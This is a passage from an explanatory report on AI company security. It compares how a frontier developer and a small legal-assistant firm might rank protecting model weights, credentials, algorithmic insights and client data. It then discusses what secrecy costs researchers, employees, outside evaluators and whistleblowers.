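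The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, takes a broader view of what a data centre has to protect. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists proprietary algorithms and training data alongside weights. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has also begun work on the subject with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of threats and security gaps.

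### Two companies with different priorities

Consider two companies. The first is a developer that sells older models to the public and has an unreleased model that is far better than any open model at finding software flaws. The second has 30 employees and pays a large AI company for access to a model, which it uses to sell law firms an assistant that answers questions about their case files. The ranking for each company is again a judgement about order only, and parts in the same row are roughly equal.

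| Order | Developer with an unreleased model | Company using someone else's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, and credentials that give access to them | Credentials |
| 2 | Algorithmic insights | Clients' files and conversations |
| 3 | Dangerous test answers; users' conversations | Tool code |
| 4 | Private tests; reasoning traces; expert-written data | System prompt; private tests |
| 5 | Scaffold code; feature flags; system prompts | Feature flags |

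The developer puts weights first because a thief could use the model at once, no free model is as good, and nobody could take the copy back. Insights come second. They could help a rival for longer than the weights would, but only a few organisations could use them, and the developer can't protect them as reliably. Dangerous test answers and users' conversations share third place because leaking them would harm different people in ways that are hard to compare. The developer's prompts and ordinary scaffold come last, since outsiders can extract the prompts and download scaffolds that are nearly as good.

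The legal assistant's model supplier guards the weights, so a thief who broke into the developer's systems would not find them. The thief might find a database password that opens every client's files, so credentials rank first. They also take little effort to protect. The files themselves rank second because the developer can't undo a leak of confidential legal advice. The developer's logs also rank second, including any encrypted reasoning from the model, because researchers have recovered credentials and personal information from such reasoning.

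Tool code comes third because it controls whose files the assistant may open. If the code runs on the company's servers, keeping it private makes flaws harder to find, though the permission checks still have to work if it leaks. The system prompt may be a large part of what a small company has built, but it ranks lower because customers can probably extract it anyway.

The two companies also face different thieves. An intelligence service might spend a year trying to steal the developer's unreleased model, so the developer would be taking a great risk if it had only good passwords. The small company is more likely to be harmed by an automated search that finds a forgotten key, as in Symantec's experiment, and it would gain little from a shielded building.

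Either order can change. Once an open model is as good at finding flaws as the developer's model, a leak of the developer's weights adds much less danger, and the developer's most valuable secret may then be a new training method. If the legal company trains an open-weight model on its clients' files, the retrained weights need the same protection as the files, because the model may have memorized passages from confidential documents.

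### The case against putting weights first

Algorithmic insights are a strong candidate for the top of the ranking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A competitor that stole the idea before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, even though the theft would not have given it a working model. Its advantage would have grown with each generation.

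This is a good argument for a developer whose main worry is a state with its own strong AI programme. It is even stronger if the developer has found a new method but not yet trained a model with it, since there are no new weights to steal. Still, a company should consider how much harm its spending will prevent, as well as how bad each leak would be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Because insights leak so easily, the same money will usually protect weights more reliably.

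A company can't fully protect its insights if it neglects its weights, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods behind them. RAND's security levels for insights therefore include its protections for weights. In most cases, the practical choice is how much protection to add for insights once the weights are reasonably secure.

Credentials could also be ranked first, because people steal them far more often than model weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials. As of December 2025, no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

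A company should secure its credentials first, because that is quick and cheap, and it can still spend most of its security budget on protecting the model weights. Better control of credentials also protects the weights, since an employee's stolen login is one of the most obvious ways to reach them.

### What secrecy costs

Much of the harm from secrecy falls on the company's own researchers, who learn less from one another when their work is strictly compartmentalised. At RAND's highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

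The rules can also intrude on employees' private lives. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting personal relationships, reviewing what staff publish, and requiring them to take holidays so that substitutes might notice anything suspicious. The fifth level adds living quarters at the workplace. Such rules could drive away people the company needs, including some who work on safety.

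The experts in RAND's study disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption these measures would cause. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. Views also differed by background. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms, which most of those from intelligence agencies considered essential against a hostile state.

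Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. California's law lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. Some removals are sensible, since a full description of a model's defences would help a thief. But readers can't easily tell whether a removal protects the public or hides a weakness. The law reduces this problem by requiring developers to explain removals where they can and to keep the complete text for five years.

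More outside scrutiny can make a leak more likely. The EU's code calls for companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without access to that version, evaluators might measure only how well the model refuses. But each additional person with such access is another possible source of a leak, so the code requires evaluators to have their own security procedures. Companies can reduce the risk further by letting evaluators test the model on company premises without receiving a copy of the weights.

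Strict rules about outside contact may also discourage employees from reporting dangers. An engineer who has to clear every public statement might assume that speaking to a regulator is forbidden too. RAND includes whistleblower protection from the second level upwards, but it is useful only if employees know before anything goes wrong whom they may contact and what they may disclose.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by ending secrecy that no longer protects anything. If a rival publishes a training method, a company has little reason to stop two of its research teams from discussing it. If each secret had a review date, someone would have to decide whether it still needs protection.
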